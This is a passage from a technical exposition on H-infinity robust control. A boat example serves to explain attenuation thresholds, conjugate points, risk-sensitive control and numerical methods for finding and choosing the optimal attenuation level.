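On an endless run, the constants climb toward the positive solution of $M^2 - M - 1/s = 0$, where $s = 1 - 1/\gamma^2$. When $\gamma^2 = 2$, that solution is 2, so the constants approach $\gamma^2$ without passing it. When $\gamma^2$ is between 1 and 2, the solution is larger than 2, so the constants eventually pass $\gamma^2$. When $\gamma^2$ is 1 or less, the first constant already fails the test. This proves that $\gamma^* = \sqrt 2$, about 1.414, and that no controller for the boat improves on the full correction.

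The boat's game still has a finite value exactly at the threshold. Under the full correction, each push adds $2w^2$ to the cost and carries a penalty of $2w^2$, so every push gives the adversary the same payoff, which is $2x_0^2$ from a starting distance $x_0$. With random noise, the added cost and the penalty no longer cancel. In the setting of Lee and colleagues, the adversary sees the current step's noise $n$ before choosing its push, so its net gain from each step is $2(n+w)^2 - 2w^2 = 2n^2 + 4nw$. This gain grows without bound as the adversary pushes harder in the direction of the noise, so their condition for a finite value is a strict inequality.

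A designer who solves the equation for the constant $M$ but doesn't compare it with $\gamma^2$ may not notice the breakdown. At $\gamma^2 = 1.8$, the boat's equation still has a positive solution, $M = 2.081$, and the usual formula still gives a stable controller, which corrects 108 percent of the error. The design required a gain below 1.34, but this controller's gain is 1.60, worse than that of full correction. The formula for the disturbance also still gives a value, but that push now minimizes the player's payoff.

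### How the threshold depends on the run and on what the controller knows

The disturbance player can always do nothing for the first steps of a longer run and then play the shorter game, so lengthening a run never lowers $\gamma^*$. The second column of the table gives the boat's threshold with a penalty of $x^2$ on the final position.

| Steps | $\gamma^*$ when the controller sees each state | $\gamma^*$ when it fixes all inputs in advance |
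|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.307 | 1.618 |
| 3 | 1.388 | 2.247 |
| 4 | 1.408 | 2.879 |
| 10 | 1.414 | 6.691 |
| endless | 1.414 | none |

An attenuation level that works on short runs can fail on longer ones. The threshold also depends on the weight on the final state. If the penalty on the final position is $5x^2$, the adversary can wait until the last step to push, and the threshold is $\sqrt 5$, about 2.24, for every finite number of steps.

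An unknown starting state raises the threshold in the same way as an extra step. Zhang and colleagues count the energy of the starting state as part of the disturbance. For the boat, an unknown starting distance then acts like a push before the first move, so the two-step threshold rises from 1.307 to 1.388, the three-step value.

In the last column, the controller commits to a sequence of inputs before the run. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm to Stationary Points* (Roulet, Fazel and colleagues, 2019) treats games of this kind. Fixed inputs shift the path of the state but leave the quadratic term in $w$ unchanged, so they cannot affect whether the game breaks down. The threshold comes from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that contains only the dynamics and the state weights. For the boat, it grows roughly in proportion to the length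 of the run and equals the threshold for doing nothing, so all of the improvement to 1.414 comes from feedback.

A controller that sees only noisy measurements falls between these extremes. It has to estimate the state, and Pan and Başar's conditions for this case involve a second Riccati equation for the estimate. The game can break down if either equation fails, or if both solutions exist but are jointly too large. The optimal level with noisy measurements is therefore at least as high as the level at which either equation fails by itself.

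### Conjugate points in continuous time

In continuous time, the test $\gamma^2 > m$ cannot fail at any single step. Over a short interval $dt$, a push $w$ incurs a penalty of $\gamma^2 w^2\,dt$ and moves the state by $w\,dt$. The quadratic part of its gain is proportional to $(dt)^2$, which is negligible next to the penalty. The disturbance player can therefore profit only by building up an effect over time. When such a buildup is profitable, the solution of the Riccati equation, computed backwards from the end of the run, grows to infinity before it reaches the start. The time at which this happens is called a conjugate point, a term from the calculus of variations.

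The continuous-time boat shows how this happens. Let $\tau$ be the time left in the run, $P(\tau)\,x^2$ the value of the game from distance $x$, and let the final position cost nothing. The Riccati equation is

$$\frac{dP}{d\tau} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)P^2, \qquad P(0) = 0$$

When $\gamma > 1$, the second term is negative and holds $P$ below a fixed limit. When $\gamma < 1$, it is positive, so growth feeds on itself, and the solution is

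$$P(\tau) = \frac{\tan(c\,\tau)}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2} - 1}$$

The tangent reaches infinity at $\tau = \pi/(2c)$. At $\gamma = 0.8$ this is about 2.09 time units before the end, so the game has a finite value only on shorter runs. The optimal level is about 0.54 for a run of length 1 and 0.95 for a run of length 5, and it approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

Pan and Başar state that for finite runs below the optimal level, the Riccati equation has at least one conjugate point during the run and the value of the game is infinite. In *Conjugate Points and Existence of Value*, Başar and Bernhard (2008) extend the analysis to infinite runs, where the stability of the controlled system is also a concern.

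A conjugate point does not always destroy the game, however. Bernhard gives an example that lasts from time 0 to time 2:

$$\dot x = (2-t)\,u + t\,v, \qquad J = \tfrac12 x(2)^2 + \int_0^2 (u^2 - v^2)\,dt$$

The minimizing player, who chooses $u$, moves the state more easily in the first half of the game, and the maximizing player, who chooses $v$, moves it more easily in the second. The Riccati solution, $P(t) = 1/\big(2(1-t)^2\big)$, is infinite at the halfway point, $t = 1$, but positive and finite on both sides. A game that starts at $t = 1$ with any nonzero state has an unlimited payoff, but one that starts earlier has a finite value because the minimizing player can bring the state to exactly zero at $t = 1$.

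Bernhard calls this an even conjugate point. It is similar to the boat example at $\gamma^2 = 2$, but in continuous time. In both, the controller keeps the objective bounded only by cancelling the whole error. This example is just as sensitive, since with any final weight larger than one half, $P$ would turn negative before $t = 1$ and the maximizing player could increase the objective without bound.

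### A single controller's own threshold

Each controller has its own threshold, equal to its gain, and the optimal level is the threshold of the best controller. For the boat, the LQR controller corrects 0.618 of the error at each step and has a gain of 1.90. At attenuation levels between 1.41 and 1.90, the game has a finite value, but a disturbance player facing the LQR controller can make its payoff arbitrarily large.

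At $\gamma = 1.7$, for example, each unit of energy carries a penalty of 2.89. Suppose the player starts with the boat at rest and makes five pushes of size 1 in a row. Against LQR, the pushes cause a total cost of 14.88, including the cost of returning to the mark afterwards, and the penalty is $5 \times 2.89 = 14.45$. The player gains 0.43 and can make this gain arbitrarily large by scaling up the pushes. Against the full correction, the same pushes cause a cost of 10, so the player loses 4.45.

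Lee and colleagues give the two thresholds separate symbols, one for the lowest gain that any controller can achieve and one for the gain under LQR. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, work with the set of all linear controllers that are robustly stabilizing at a given level. For the boat, this set is an interval of feedback gains that shrinks as $\gamma$ falls:

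| $\gamma$ | Feedback gains that hold | LQR (0.618) included? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 to 1.214 | yes |
| 1.7 | 0.727 to 1.118 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.894 to 1.039 | no |
| 1.414 | closes on 1 | no |

An infinite payoff against one controller therefore does not show that $\gamma$ is below $\gamma^*$, because another controller may still keep the payoff finite at that level. The breakdown is a property of the game itself only when the interval is empty.

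A program that searches for a good controller by small adjustments can accidentally step outside this set. In ordinary LQR, the cost rises toward infinity as a controller approaches instability, which steers the search away from the edge. Zhang and colleagues point out that the game's objective does not reliably do this, because it can stay finite right up to the edge. At $\gamma = 1.7$ and a starting distance of 1, the worst payoff under the best controller is 1.83. It rises only to about 2.10 as the feedback gain falls to 0.727, and just below 0.727 it is infinite.

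### Extreme aversion to risk

The same threshold appears in a problem without an opponent, that of the risk-averse controller from the previous section, which faces only random noise. Written out, the quantity it minimizes is

$$J_\beta = \frac{2}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E} \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{cost}\right)$$

For small $\beta$, this is close to the average cost plus $\beta/4$ times its variance.

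A single step is enough to see why this leads back to the game. Let the noise $w$ have a standard normal distribution, and let $y = x + u$ be the error that the controller leaves behind. The exponential average of the future cost $m(y+w)^2$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\,m\,(y+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{\beta}\,\right]\right) dw$$

With $\gamma^2 = 1/\beta$, the expression in square brackets is the disturbance player's payoff. The game's penalty on a large push corresponds to the low probability of a large push under the noise. If $\gamma^2 > m$, the integrand is a bell curve that peaks at the worst-case push, and its area depends on $y$ only through the height of the peak. Taking logarithms leaves the inflated cost $F y^2$ from the game plus a constant that the controller can't influence, so both problems have the same optimal controller. If $\gamma^2 \le m$, the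 exponential grows at least as fast as the normal distribution decays, so the integral is infinite.

Cui and colleagues set out the equivalence for endless runs. They define the critical level as the smallest $\gamma$ above which the game's Riccati equation has a solution, or equivalently, above which some controller keeps the exponential cost finite. For the boat with noise of variance 1, the limit is $\beta = 0.5$, because under the full correction each noise term $w$ adds $2w^2$ to the cost, and the average of $\exp(\beta w^2)$ is finite only when $\beta < 0.5$. The LQR controller has a lower limit, $\beta = 0.276$. Both limits are inversely proportional to the noise variance, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts the boat's limit from 0.5 to 0.125.

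The mathematician Peter Whittle called this failure neurotic breakdown. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* use the term for the point at which the cost becomes infinite under every policy. Caution is still useful before that point. In the slides' numerical example, raising the risk parameter from 0 to 2 reduces the standard deviation of the cost from 0.387 to 0.348, though it increases the average from 0.320 to 0.386. The breakdown concerns the criterion more than the boat's behavior, because under the full correction the boat's cost per step has an average of 2 and a variance of 8 whatever value of $\beta$ the designer had in mind.

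Neurotic breakdown can also occur with non-quadratic costs. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) defines it for general convex costs, where it can occur even if the cost of every step is finite. For systems whose state can also jump at random, *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) stresses that one must determine which risk parameters avoid breakdown before using a risk-sensitive criterion.

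*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) applies the equivalence to learning. It trains a controller against a hypothetical adversary in a linear-quadratic game and proves that the method converges to the game's equilibrium, which also solves the risk-sensitive problem.

Economists reached the same threshold by studying how a policymaker should act when the model of the economy may be wrong. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) let an imaginary opponent distort the model, and penalize the opponent by $\theta$ per unit of relative entropy, a statistical measure of how far the distorted model is from the original. In a linear model with normally distributed shocks, the opponent shifts the average shock, and the entropy is half the square of that shift, so $\theta$ plays the role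 of $\gamma^2$. At $\theta = \infty$ the penalty rules out any distortion, and the policymaker solves an ordinary control problem.

Hansen and Sargent apply this to a small model of monetary policy, comparing the ordinary interest-rate rule with more cautious rules designed for $\theta = 25$ and $\theta \approx 12$. The cautious rules do worse if the model is correct but better once it is sufficiently wrong.

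Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, call a value of $\theta$ admissible if some decision rule keeps the objective above minus infinity. The sign differs from that in the control game because their decision maker maximizes utility. Every value larger than an admissible one is also admissible, because raising $\theta$ only weakens the opponent. The admissible values thus have a greatest lower bound, which Hansen and Sargent elsewhere call the breakdown point.

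These economic models discount the future, which lowers the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effect of a push on the boat's cost arrives one step later and counts for only 90 percent, while the penalty for the push counts in full immediately. The threshold for $\gamma^2$ therefore falls from 2 to 1.8. An attenuation level that is too low for the undiscounted boat can look acceptable in a discounted version of the same problem.

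### Systems that saturate

The infinite value is a product of the linear model, since no real current pushes with infinite force and no boat drifts infinitely far. Roulet and colleagues note that the exponential cost is well defined at every level of risk aversion if the dynamics are bounded, but otherwise may exist only at low levels. If the disturbance player can push by at most $W$ per step, the three pushes in the example at $\gamma^2 = 1.8$ give it a payoff of $0.166\,W^2$ against the controller described there. With $W = 1$ this payoff is small, and a designer might reasonably ignore it.

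But the cap does not restore the guarantee, because the scaling argument also applies to smaller disturbances. A disturbance that pushes the gain above the attenuation level still does so at a thousandth of its size. For disturbances that small, a nonlinear system behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation if both the system and the controller are smooth near the resting point. A controller that is smooth there therefore can't guarantee a gain below the optimal level of the linear approximation, even if large disturbances never occur.

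The role of gamma also changes abruptly at $\gamma^*$. Above $\gamma^*$, if the system starts from rest and the controller is well chosen, the penalty alone is enough to keep the opponent from pushing at all. Below $\gamma^*$, the opponent gains by scaling up its pushes until it meets some other limit, and that limit, rather than the penalty, determines how large the disturbance becomes.

Pan and Başar study nearly linear systems by adding small nonlinear terms, whose size is set by a parameter $\varepsilon$, to the dynamics and the cost. They require that the added drift grow at most in proportion to the state. For any $\gamma$ above the linear system's optimal level, the controller designed for the linear system still achieves that $\gamma$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and they give a way to compute how small it must be. For any $\gamma$ below the optimal level, no controller achieves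 it when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The nonlinear system's optimal level therefore converges to the linear system's as the nonlinear terms shrink. On finite runs, the result for levels below the optimum requires a positive penalty on every direction of the final state.

With noisy measurements and a finite run, the linear design doesn't always work unchanged on the nonlinear system. The designer may first have to place less confidence in the initial state estimate. The guarantee then holds again if the nonlinear terms are small enough.

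These theorems do not cover a saturating engine, because they allow complicated nonlinear dependence on the state but require the dynamics to be linear in the input and the disturbance. Limiting the engine's force can make the breakdown worse. Suppose the boat's engine can correct by at most 1 per step while the current can push by 2. The current can then move the boat at least 1 farther from its mark at every step, whatever the controller does. At $\gamma = 2$, seven such pushes carry a penalty of $7 \times 4 \times 4 = 112$, while the squared distances alone add at least $1 + 4 + 9 + \dots + 49 = 140$ to the cost. As the number of steps increases, the cost grows with its cube while the penalty grows only linearly, so on an endless run the value is infinite at every attenuation level, even though the disturbance is bounded.

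The penalized game can still provide bounds for such systems. Summers and Goulart study control problems that are hard to solve exactly because both the input and the disturbance are limited. They look for a game without these limits, but with an H-infinity-style penalty on the disturbance, whose value is easy to compute and never exceeds the worst-case cost of the real problem. Of these games, they pick the one with the highest value. An engineer can then use that value to see how far a practical controller might be from the best possible one.

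## Finding the optimal level and choosing one above it

For the boat, a short calculation gives $\gamma^* = \sqrt 2$. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers have to search for the optimal level. A controller that keeps the gain below 1.5 also keeps it below 1.6, 2 and every larger number. So if one attenuation level is achievable, every higher level is too, and if one is out of reach, so is every lower one. As $\gamma$ rises from zero, feasibility changes only once, at $\gamma^*$. Bisection can therefore find it:

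1. Find a low level that fails the feasibility test and a high level that passes it.
2. Test the midpoint.
3. If the midpoint passes, make it the new high level. Otherwise make it the new low level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the two levels are closer than a chosen tolerance, and keep the controller for the high level.

The gain of any stabilizing controller is achievable, so it can serve as a high level to start from. LQR has a gain of 1.90 on the boat, so 2 is a safe choice. Without such a controller, one can double a trial level until it passes. Damm, Benner and Hauth (2017), in *Computing the stochastic H∞-norm*, bracket a related quantity this way and stop when the interval is shorter than a fixed tolerance. In the free package Scilab, the user gives the search routine, *gamitg*, a relative accuracy instead.

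When the controller sees the whole state, the test is the one from the game: the constant Riccati solution $M$ must be positive semidefinite and smaller than $\gamma^2 I$. For the boat, this means comparing the number $M$ with $\gamma^2$. Starting from the interval between 1, which fails, and 2, which passes, the search goes as follows:

| Trial $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2$ | $M$ | Result | Remaining interval |
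|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.250 | 1.932 | pass | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.563 | 2.240 | fail | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 1.375 | 1.891 | 2.040 | fail | 1.375 to 1.5 |
| 1.4375 | 2.066 | 1.979 | pass | 1.375 to 1.4375 |
| 1.40625 | 1.978 | 2.008 | fail | 1.40625 to 1.4375 |
| 1.421875 | 2.022 | 1.993 | pass | 1.40625 to 1.421875 |

Six tests leave an interval of width 1/64 around 1.414. Twenty would narrow it to about a millionth.

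Running the game backwards step by step would also detect the three failures. The levels 1.25, 1.375 and 1.40625 lie just below the boat's thresholds for runs of two, three and four steps, so the recursion breaks down within two, three and four steps respectively. The recursion can't confirm that a level passes, because it might still break down on a longer run, so the test uses the constant solution.

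The search can also go faster than halving the interval at each step. The controller for $\gamma = 1.5$ has an actual gain of 1.467, so after the first test the high level could drop to 1.467. This shortcut requires computing the gain of a given controller, which is a separate problem with its own algorithms.

### Three conditions when measurements are noisy

A controller that sees only noisy measurements has to pass a longer test. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, gave it in the form that textbooks still use. Their system runs in continuous time:

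$$\dot x = A x + B_1 w + B_2 u, \qquad z = C_1 x + D_{12} u, \qquad y = C_2 x + D_{21} w$$

Here $y$ is the measurement and $w$ contains both the disturbance and the measurement noise. After some scaling that gives the control effort and the measurement noise unit weight, the test involves two Riccati equations:

$$A^{\top} X + X A + C_1^{\top} C_1 - X\left(B_2 B_2^{\top} - \gamma^{-2} B_1 B_1^{\top}\right) X = 0$$

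$$A Y + Y A^{\top} + B_1 B_1^{\top} - Y\left(C_2^{\top} C_2 - \gamma^{-2} C_1^{\top} C_1\right) Y = 0$$

The first belongs to the game with a fully visible state, and the second to the problem of estimating the state. A stabilizing controller with a gain below $\gamma$ exists if and only if three conditions hold:

- The first equation has a stabilizing solution $X$ that is positive semidefinite.
- The second equation has a stabilizing solution $Y$ that is positive semidefinite.
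- The spectral radius of $XY$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below $\gamma^2$.

A solution $X$ is stabilizing if the state decays to zero when both players use the strategies that $X$ defines. The condition on $Y$ is the dual condition for estimation. When all three conditions hold, explicit formulas give a controller with no more internal states than the system. The standard method before 1989 required solving several Riccati equations of increasing size and often produced much larger controllers.

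Software has to check that $X$ exists and is positive semidefinite. Doyle and colleagues point out that if $X$ grows to infinity at some level, the equation may have a stabilizing solution again below that level, but that solution is no longer positive semidefinite. The corresponding controller would formally meet the gain bound without stabilizing the system.

A boat in continuous time with a noisy position sensor shows how the conditions interact. Its velocity is $u + w_1$, its measurement is $x + w_2$, and its cost is still $x^2 + u^2$. Both equations reduce to the same one:

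$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right) X^2 = 1, \qquad Y = X$$

Each has a positive solution whenever $\gamma > 1$. The third condition is stricter:

$$XY = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 - 1} < \gamma^2 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \gamma^2 > 2$$

At $\gamma = 1.3$, for instance, both solutions exist, but their product, 2.45, exceeds $\gamma^2 = 1.69$. Sensor noise raises the optimal level from 1 to $\sqrt 2$, which happens to match the optimal level of the discrete boat.

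Doyle and colleagues expected the third condition to fail first in most systems as $\gamma$ falls, because $X$ typically grows without bound as its own condition approaches failure, which usually makes the product too large before that condition fails. *H-Infinity Norm Calculation via a State Space Formulation*, a work from Virginia Tech, reports numerical cases in which the Riccati conditions fail first, so a program should test all three conditions at every level.

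### Computing the gain of a fixed controller

Once an engineer has chosen a controller, the controlled system is fixed, and its gain is the peak of its frequency curve. Sampling the curve at many frequencies can miss a narrow peak. A matrix test avoids this. For a stable system $\dot x = Ax + Bw$, $z = Cx$, Doyle and colleagues form the Hamiltonian matrix

$$H(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} A & \gamma^{-2} B B^{\top} \\ -C^{\top} C & -A^{\top} \end{pmatrix}$$

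The gain is below $\gamma$ exactly when $H(\gamma)$ has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. An imaginary eigenvalue $i\omega$ means the system can amplify an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ by exactly $\gamma$. For a system with one input and one output, these eigenvalues mark the frequencies where the curve of amplification against frequency crosses $\gamma$, so there are none when $\gamma$ is above the peak.

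For the continuous-time boat with perfect measurements, LQR sets $u = -x$. The Hamiltonian matrix of the resulting system has eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt{1 - 2/\gamma^2}$. They are imaginary for $\gamma$ below $\sqrt 2$ and real above it, so the gain is $\sqrt 2$. At $\gamma = 1$ they are $\pm i$, so the curve has height 1 at frequency 1.

Boyd, Balakrishnan and Kabamba (1988), in *On Computing the H_infinity-norm of a Transfer Matrix*, built a bisection on this test. It was far more efficient than searching over frequencies, and it guaranteed the accuracy of the answer. Faster methods appeared almost immediately, using the imaginary eigenvalues to locate the peak as well as to check whether $\gamma$ is too low. A level-set method starts from a height below the peak, uses the eigenvalues to find the frequency intervals where the curve lies above that height, and evaluates the curve at the middle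 of each interval. The highest value found becomes the new height. For the boat under LQR, starting at height 1 gives the interval from −1 to 1, whose midpoint is the peak, so one step is enough.

Around 1990, Bruinsma and Steinbuch, in *A fast algorithm to compute the H∞-norm of a transfer function matrix*, and Boyd and Balakrishnan (1990), in *A Regularity Result for the Singular Values of a Transfer Matrix*, independently proposed this method. Boyd and Balakrishnan also proved that it converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step once the search is close. The proof needs the curve to be smooth near its peak. This is not obvious for a system with several inputs and outputs, because its curve is the highest of several curves that may cross, and crossings can create corners. Mitchell and Overton (2021), in *On Properties of Univariate Max Functions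 at Local Maximizers*, extend the smoothness result to a wider class of problems and note that later algorithms use it to speed up the computation further.

One of those refinements replaces the midpoints with the peaks of cubic curves fitted to the ends of each interval. In the single example its inventors published, it needed four eigenvalue computations instead of the standard method's six. Benner and Mitchell (2018), in *Faster and more accurate computation of the H∞ norm via optimization*, report this comparison and also time MATLAB's standard routine. On a model with 1,006 states, the routine took 37 seconds at its default tolerance of 1 percent and 128 seconds at nearly full precision. On one with 63 states, it took 0.02 and 0.14 seconds, respectively. In their tests, the answers at the default tolerance were at most 0.74 percent too low.

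An error of that size rarely matters for judging a finished controller, but it can matter inside an automatic search, such as the program Benner and Mitchell mention that adjusts a controller's parameters to minimize its gain. If the computed gain is only roughly right, it can appear to jump between nearly identical controllers, and the search may fail. Benner and Mitchell reduce the computation needed for high precision by first finding the nearest peak with an ordinary optimizer, then using the slower eigenvalue test mainly to check for higher peaks.

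Level-set methods don't carry over directly to finding $\gamma^*$, because the best controller changes with $\gamma$ and so there is no fixed curve to maximize. They also fail for some fixed systems, such as those in which random noise multiplies the state, because no frequency curve or Hamiltonian test is available. For these systems, Damm and colleagues return to bisection and test each level by solving a Riccati equation with Newton's method. On a 2011 laptop, their method took 129 seconds for a heat-flow model with 81 states, while a general-purpose linear matrix inequality solver took 8,631 seconds. For random systems with 10 states, the general-purpose solver was faster, taking 0.11 seconds to their method's 4.43.

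### Rounding errors near the optimal level

Bisection for $\gamma^*$ spends most of its time close to $\gamma^*$, where the test is least reliable. Benner, Byers and colleagues (2006), in *A robust numerical method for the γ-iteration in H∞ control*, explain that one of the Riccati solutions often grows without limit there, or becomes so sensitive that tiny errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. In one of their examples, the optimal level is 1/2 and the solution is proportional to

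$$\frac{1}{1 - 1/(4\gamma^2)}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1 percent above its optimal value, the solution is about 51 times as large as it is for large $\gamma$. At 0.1 percent above, it is about 500 times as large.

Rounding errors in the eigenvalues can also make a Riccati solver fail. In exact arithmetic, the eigenvalues of a Hamiltonian matrix come in pairs $\pm\lambda$, and the solver uses the half with negative real parts. Close to $\gamma^*$, some pairs may lie almost on the imaginary axis. Rounding can then push both members of a pair to the same side, so the solver selects the wrong set or reports that no solution exists.

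Bisection never repeats a test, so a single wrong result can make it converge to the wrong level. Suppose rounding made the boat's test fail at 1.4375. The search would then look only between 1.4375 and 1.5, every later test would pass, and the interval would shrink toward 1.4375 instead of 1.414. If a search finishes with a long run of identical results, it is therefore worth repeating the test at the endpoint that hasn't moved.

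Benner and colleagues replace $X$ with a pair of matrices $X_1$ and $X_2$, where $X = X_2 X_1^{-1}$, so they never have to compute a diverging solution. The pair is scaled so that its entries stay below 1 in size, and if $X$ goes to infinity, $X_1$ becomes singular. This is like describing a nearly vertical line by its angle, which is an ordinary number, instead of its enormous slope. The method also keeps the eigenvalues in exact pairs. The number of operations per step is proportional to the cube of the number of states, as in ordinary Riccati methods, while methods based on linear matrix inequalities generally need the sixth power.

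Even if the search finds $\gamma^*$ accurately, the usual formulas for the controller may require inverting a singular or nearly singular matrix. A follow-up by the same group, *Robust formulas for optimal H∞ controllers* (2010), rewrites the formulas to avoid such inversions. *Using permuted graph bases in H-infinity control* (Mehrmann and Poloni, 2013) represents the solutions differently, which gives accurate results in many cases where conventional methods fail.

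More recently, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) put the computation inside the control loop in *High Performance Computing of SDRE models with Discrete Kalman Filtering for Robust H∞-Controls*. They treat an aircraft as a new linear system at every update and solve both Riccati equations again. They derive a level high enough for both equations to have solutions, instead of running a full bisection at every update. Because $X$ and $Y$ shrink as $\gamma$ grows, they can then find a level that meets the third condition with a chosen margin.

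The noisy boat shows why this takes so little work. At $\gamma = 1.3$ the product $XY$ is 2.45, which exceeds $\gamma^2 = 1.69$. Raising $\gamma^2$ can only reduce the product, so we can set $\gamma^2$ to 2.45. The product then falls to 1.69, and the condition holds.

In simulations of an F-16, Cai and colleagues held the previous command while the computer calculated the next one. Their two fast solvers gave smaller airspeed and pitch errors than MATLAB's solver in all six comparisons. When the simulations ignored computing time, all three solvers produced essentially the same flight. In a faster task, flying a quadrotor along a spiral with limited computing power, runs with MATLAB's solver ended early, while those with the fast solvers finished.

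### The price of the last few percent

Even when computed more accurately, $\gamma^*$ is not a good design choice, because in some systems no controller attains it and in others the controllers close to it react very strongly. The noisy boat shows this. For each $\gamma$, its controller estimates the position and applies a correction proportional to the estimate. The estimator gain in the table below is the rate at which the estimate moves toward each new measurement. The last column gives the average cost when the current and the sensor both produce white noise of unit intensity.

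| $\gamma$ | Correction rate | Estimator gain | Actual gain from disturbance to output | Average cost under ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 2.26 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.84 | 2.38 |
| 1.7 | 1.24 | 2.63 | 1.66 | 3.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 6.71 | 1.50 | 7.12 |
| 1.42 | 1.41 | 87.3 | 1.42 | 87.6 |
| 1.414 (limit) | 1.41 | ∞ | 1.414 | ∞ |

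Going from no adversary to $\gamma = 2$ reduces the worst-case gain by almost a quarter and raises the average cost by 19 percent. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1.5 to 1.42 reduces the gain by 5 percent but multiplies the average cost by twelve.

The correction rate stays moderate throughout, but the estimator's gain contains the factor $1/(1 - XY/\gamma^2)$, which becomes infinite exactly where the third condition fails. In the limit, the estimate equals the latest measurement, and the controller sets $u = -\sqrt 2\, y$.

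This controller attains the optimal level, with a gain of $\sqrt 2$ at every frequency, but it passes the sensor's rapid fluctuations straight to the engine. Ideal white noise has unlimited power at high frequencies, so the average cost is infinite. A real sensor and engine would respond only up to some frequency, which would keep the cost finite, but the engine would still wear out from responding to noise.

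With perfect measurements, the performance lost by choosing $\gamma$ near $\gamma^*$ depends on the system. Under ordinary noise, the discrete boat's cost is at most 24 percent higher than with LQR, even at $\gamma^*$. In continuous time, the correction rate is $1/\sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^2}$, which is 2.4 at $\gamma = 1.1$, 7.1 at 1.01 and 22 at 1.001. The average cost is 1 under LQR and rises to 1.4, 3.6 and 11 at these three levels.

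Lee and colleagues illustrate such differences with a two-state system in which the input acts on the second state, which in turn acts on the first with adjustable strength. When this link is weak, the controller has little influence on the first state, and protecting against an adversary reduces ordinary performance much more. This loss shrinks as the link gets stronger.

They also simulate a linearized Boeing 747. Under pure random noise, the LQR controller does best, but a controller designed for a modest adversary comes close. When the mean of the noise drifts slowly along a sine wave, the modest-adversary controller beats LQR, a full H-infinity design and a mixed design. No adversary chose that drift, so designing for a modest one can also help when the disturbance isn't the worst case.

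### How far above the optimum

A common starting point is a relative margin, such as 10 percent above $\gamma^*$. An absolute margin would make little sense because the scale of $\gamma$ depends on the system and the units. For the mixed design in the 747 simulation, Lee and colleagues used a bound of 1,000.

But the same margin can have very different effects on different systems. At 10 percent above the optimum, the discrete boat's average cost is 13 percent higher than under LQR, while the noisy continuous boat's cost is more than twice its minimum. It is safer to compute a table like the one above and stop where the cost begins to rise steeply. The search for $\gamma^*$ already produces several of the controllers needed for the table.

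A designer who can roughly bound the modeling error can use the small-gain theorem instead. If the error has a gain of at most $\delta$, the controlled system needs a gain below $1/\delta$. Suppose the boat's distance might grow by 40 percent per step even with no current, and the engine might deliver only half the intended force. The error gain is then $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.64$, so the boat needs a gain below 1.56, which rules out LQR, whose gain is 1.90.

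Solving the game at $\gamma = 1.56$ gives a controller that meets the requirement, but its actual gain is 1.50, so it is more conservative than necessary. The controller for $\gamma = 1.70$ also meets the requirement, with an actual gain just under 1.56, and its cost per step under ordinary noise is 1.74 instead of 1.82. A designer can find this level by bisecting on $\gamma$ again, this time comparing each controller's actual gain with the requirement.

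If $1/\delta$ lies below $\gamma^*$, no choice of $\gamma$ works. For the boat, this happens when the error gain exceeds 0.707. The designer then has to improve the model, install better hardware or use more specific knowledge about the error.

### Letting data set the level

Economists seldom have an engineer's bound on the modeling error, but they do have past data, which Hansen and Sargent use to decide which errors are worth guarding against. In their view, a sensible opponent should choose only models that are hard to tell apart from the original with the available data. There is little reason to prepare for a model that economists could have ruled out long ago.

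They measure this with a detection-error probability. For a given penalty on the opponent, they solve the game and derive the model that the opponent's worst-case strategy creates. They then simulate many records from the original model, each as long as the real one, and apply a likelihood-ratio test, which picks the model that makes a record more probable. The first error rate is the share of these records for which the test picks the worst-case model. The second is the share of records simulated from the worst-case model for which the test picks the original.

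The detection-error probability is the average of the two rates. At 50 percent, the data cannot separate the models, and near zero, they separate them almost perfectly. The designer lowers the penalty until the probability falls to a chosen threshold, often 10 or 20 percent.

For example, suppose the discrete boat has noise of variance 1 and the opponent can shift only the average of the noise. Apart from noise, the fraction of the distance that remains after each step is $1 - K$ under the original model and $1 - K + K/\gamma^2$ under the worst-case model. At $\gamma = 2$, these are 0.24 and 0.43. The likelihood-ratio test amounts to estimating the fraction from the record by least squares and picking the model whose fraction is closer to the estimate.

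With a record of 100 steps, a normal approximation to the estimate gives these values:

| $\gamma$ | Fraction left, original model | Fraction left, worst-case model | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 16% |
| 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.5% |

A threshold of 10 percent therefore leads to $\gamma \approx 1.8$, well above the optimal level of 1.41. With 400 steps of data, the same threshold gives $\gamma \approx 2.4$, because a longer record would have revealed smaller errors, so the designer can design against a weaker opponent.

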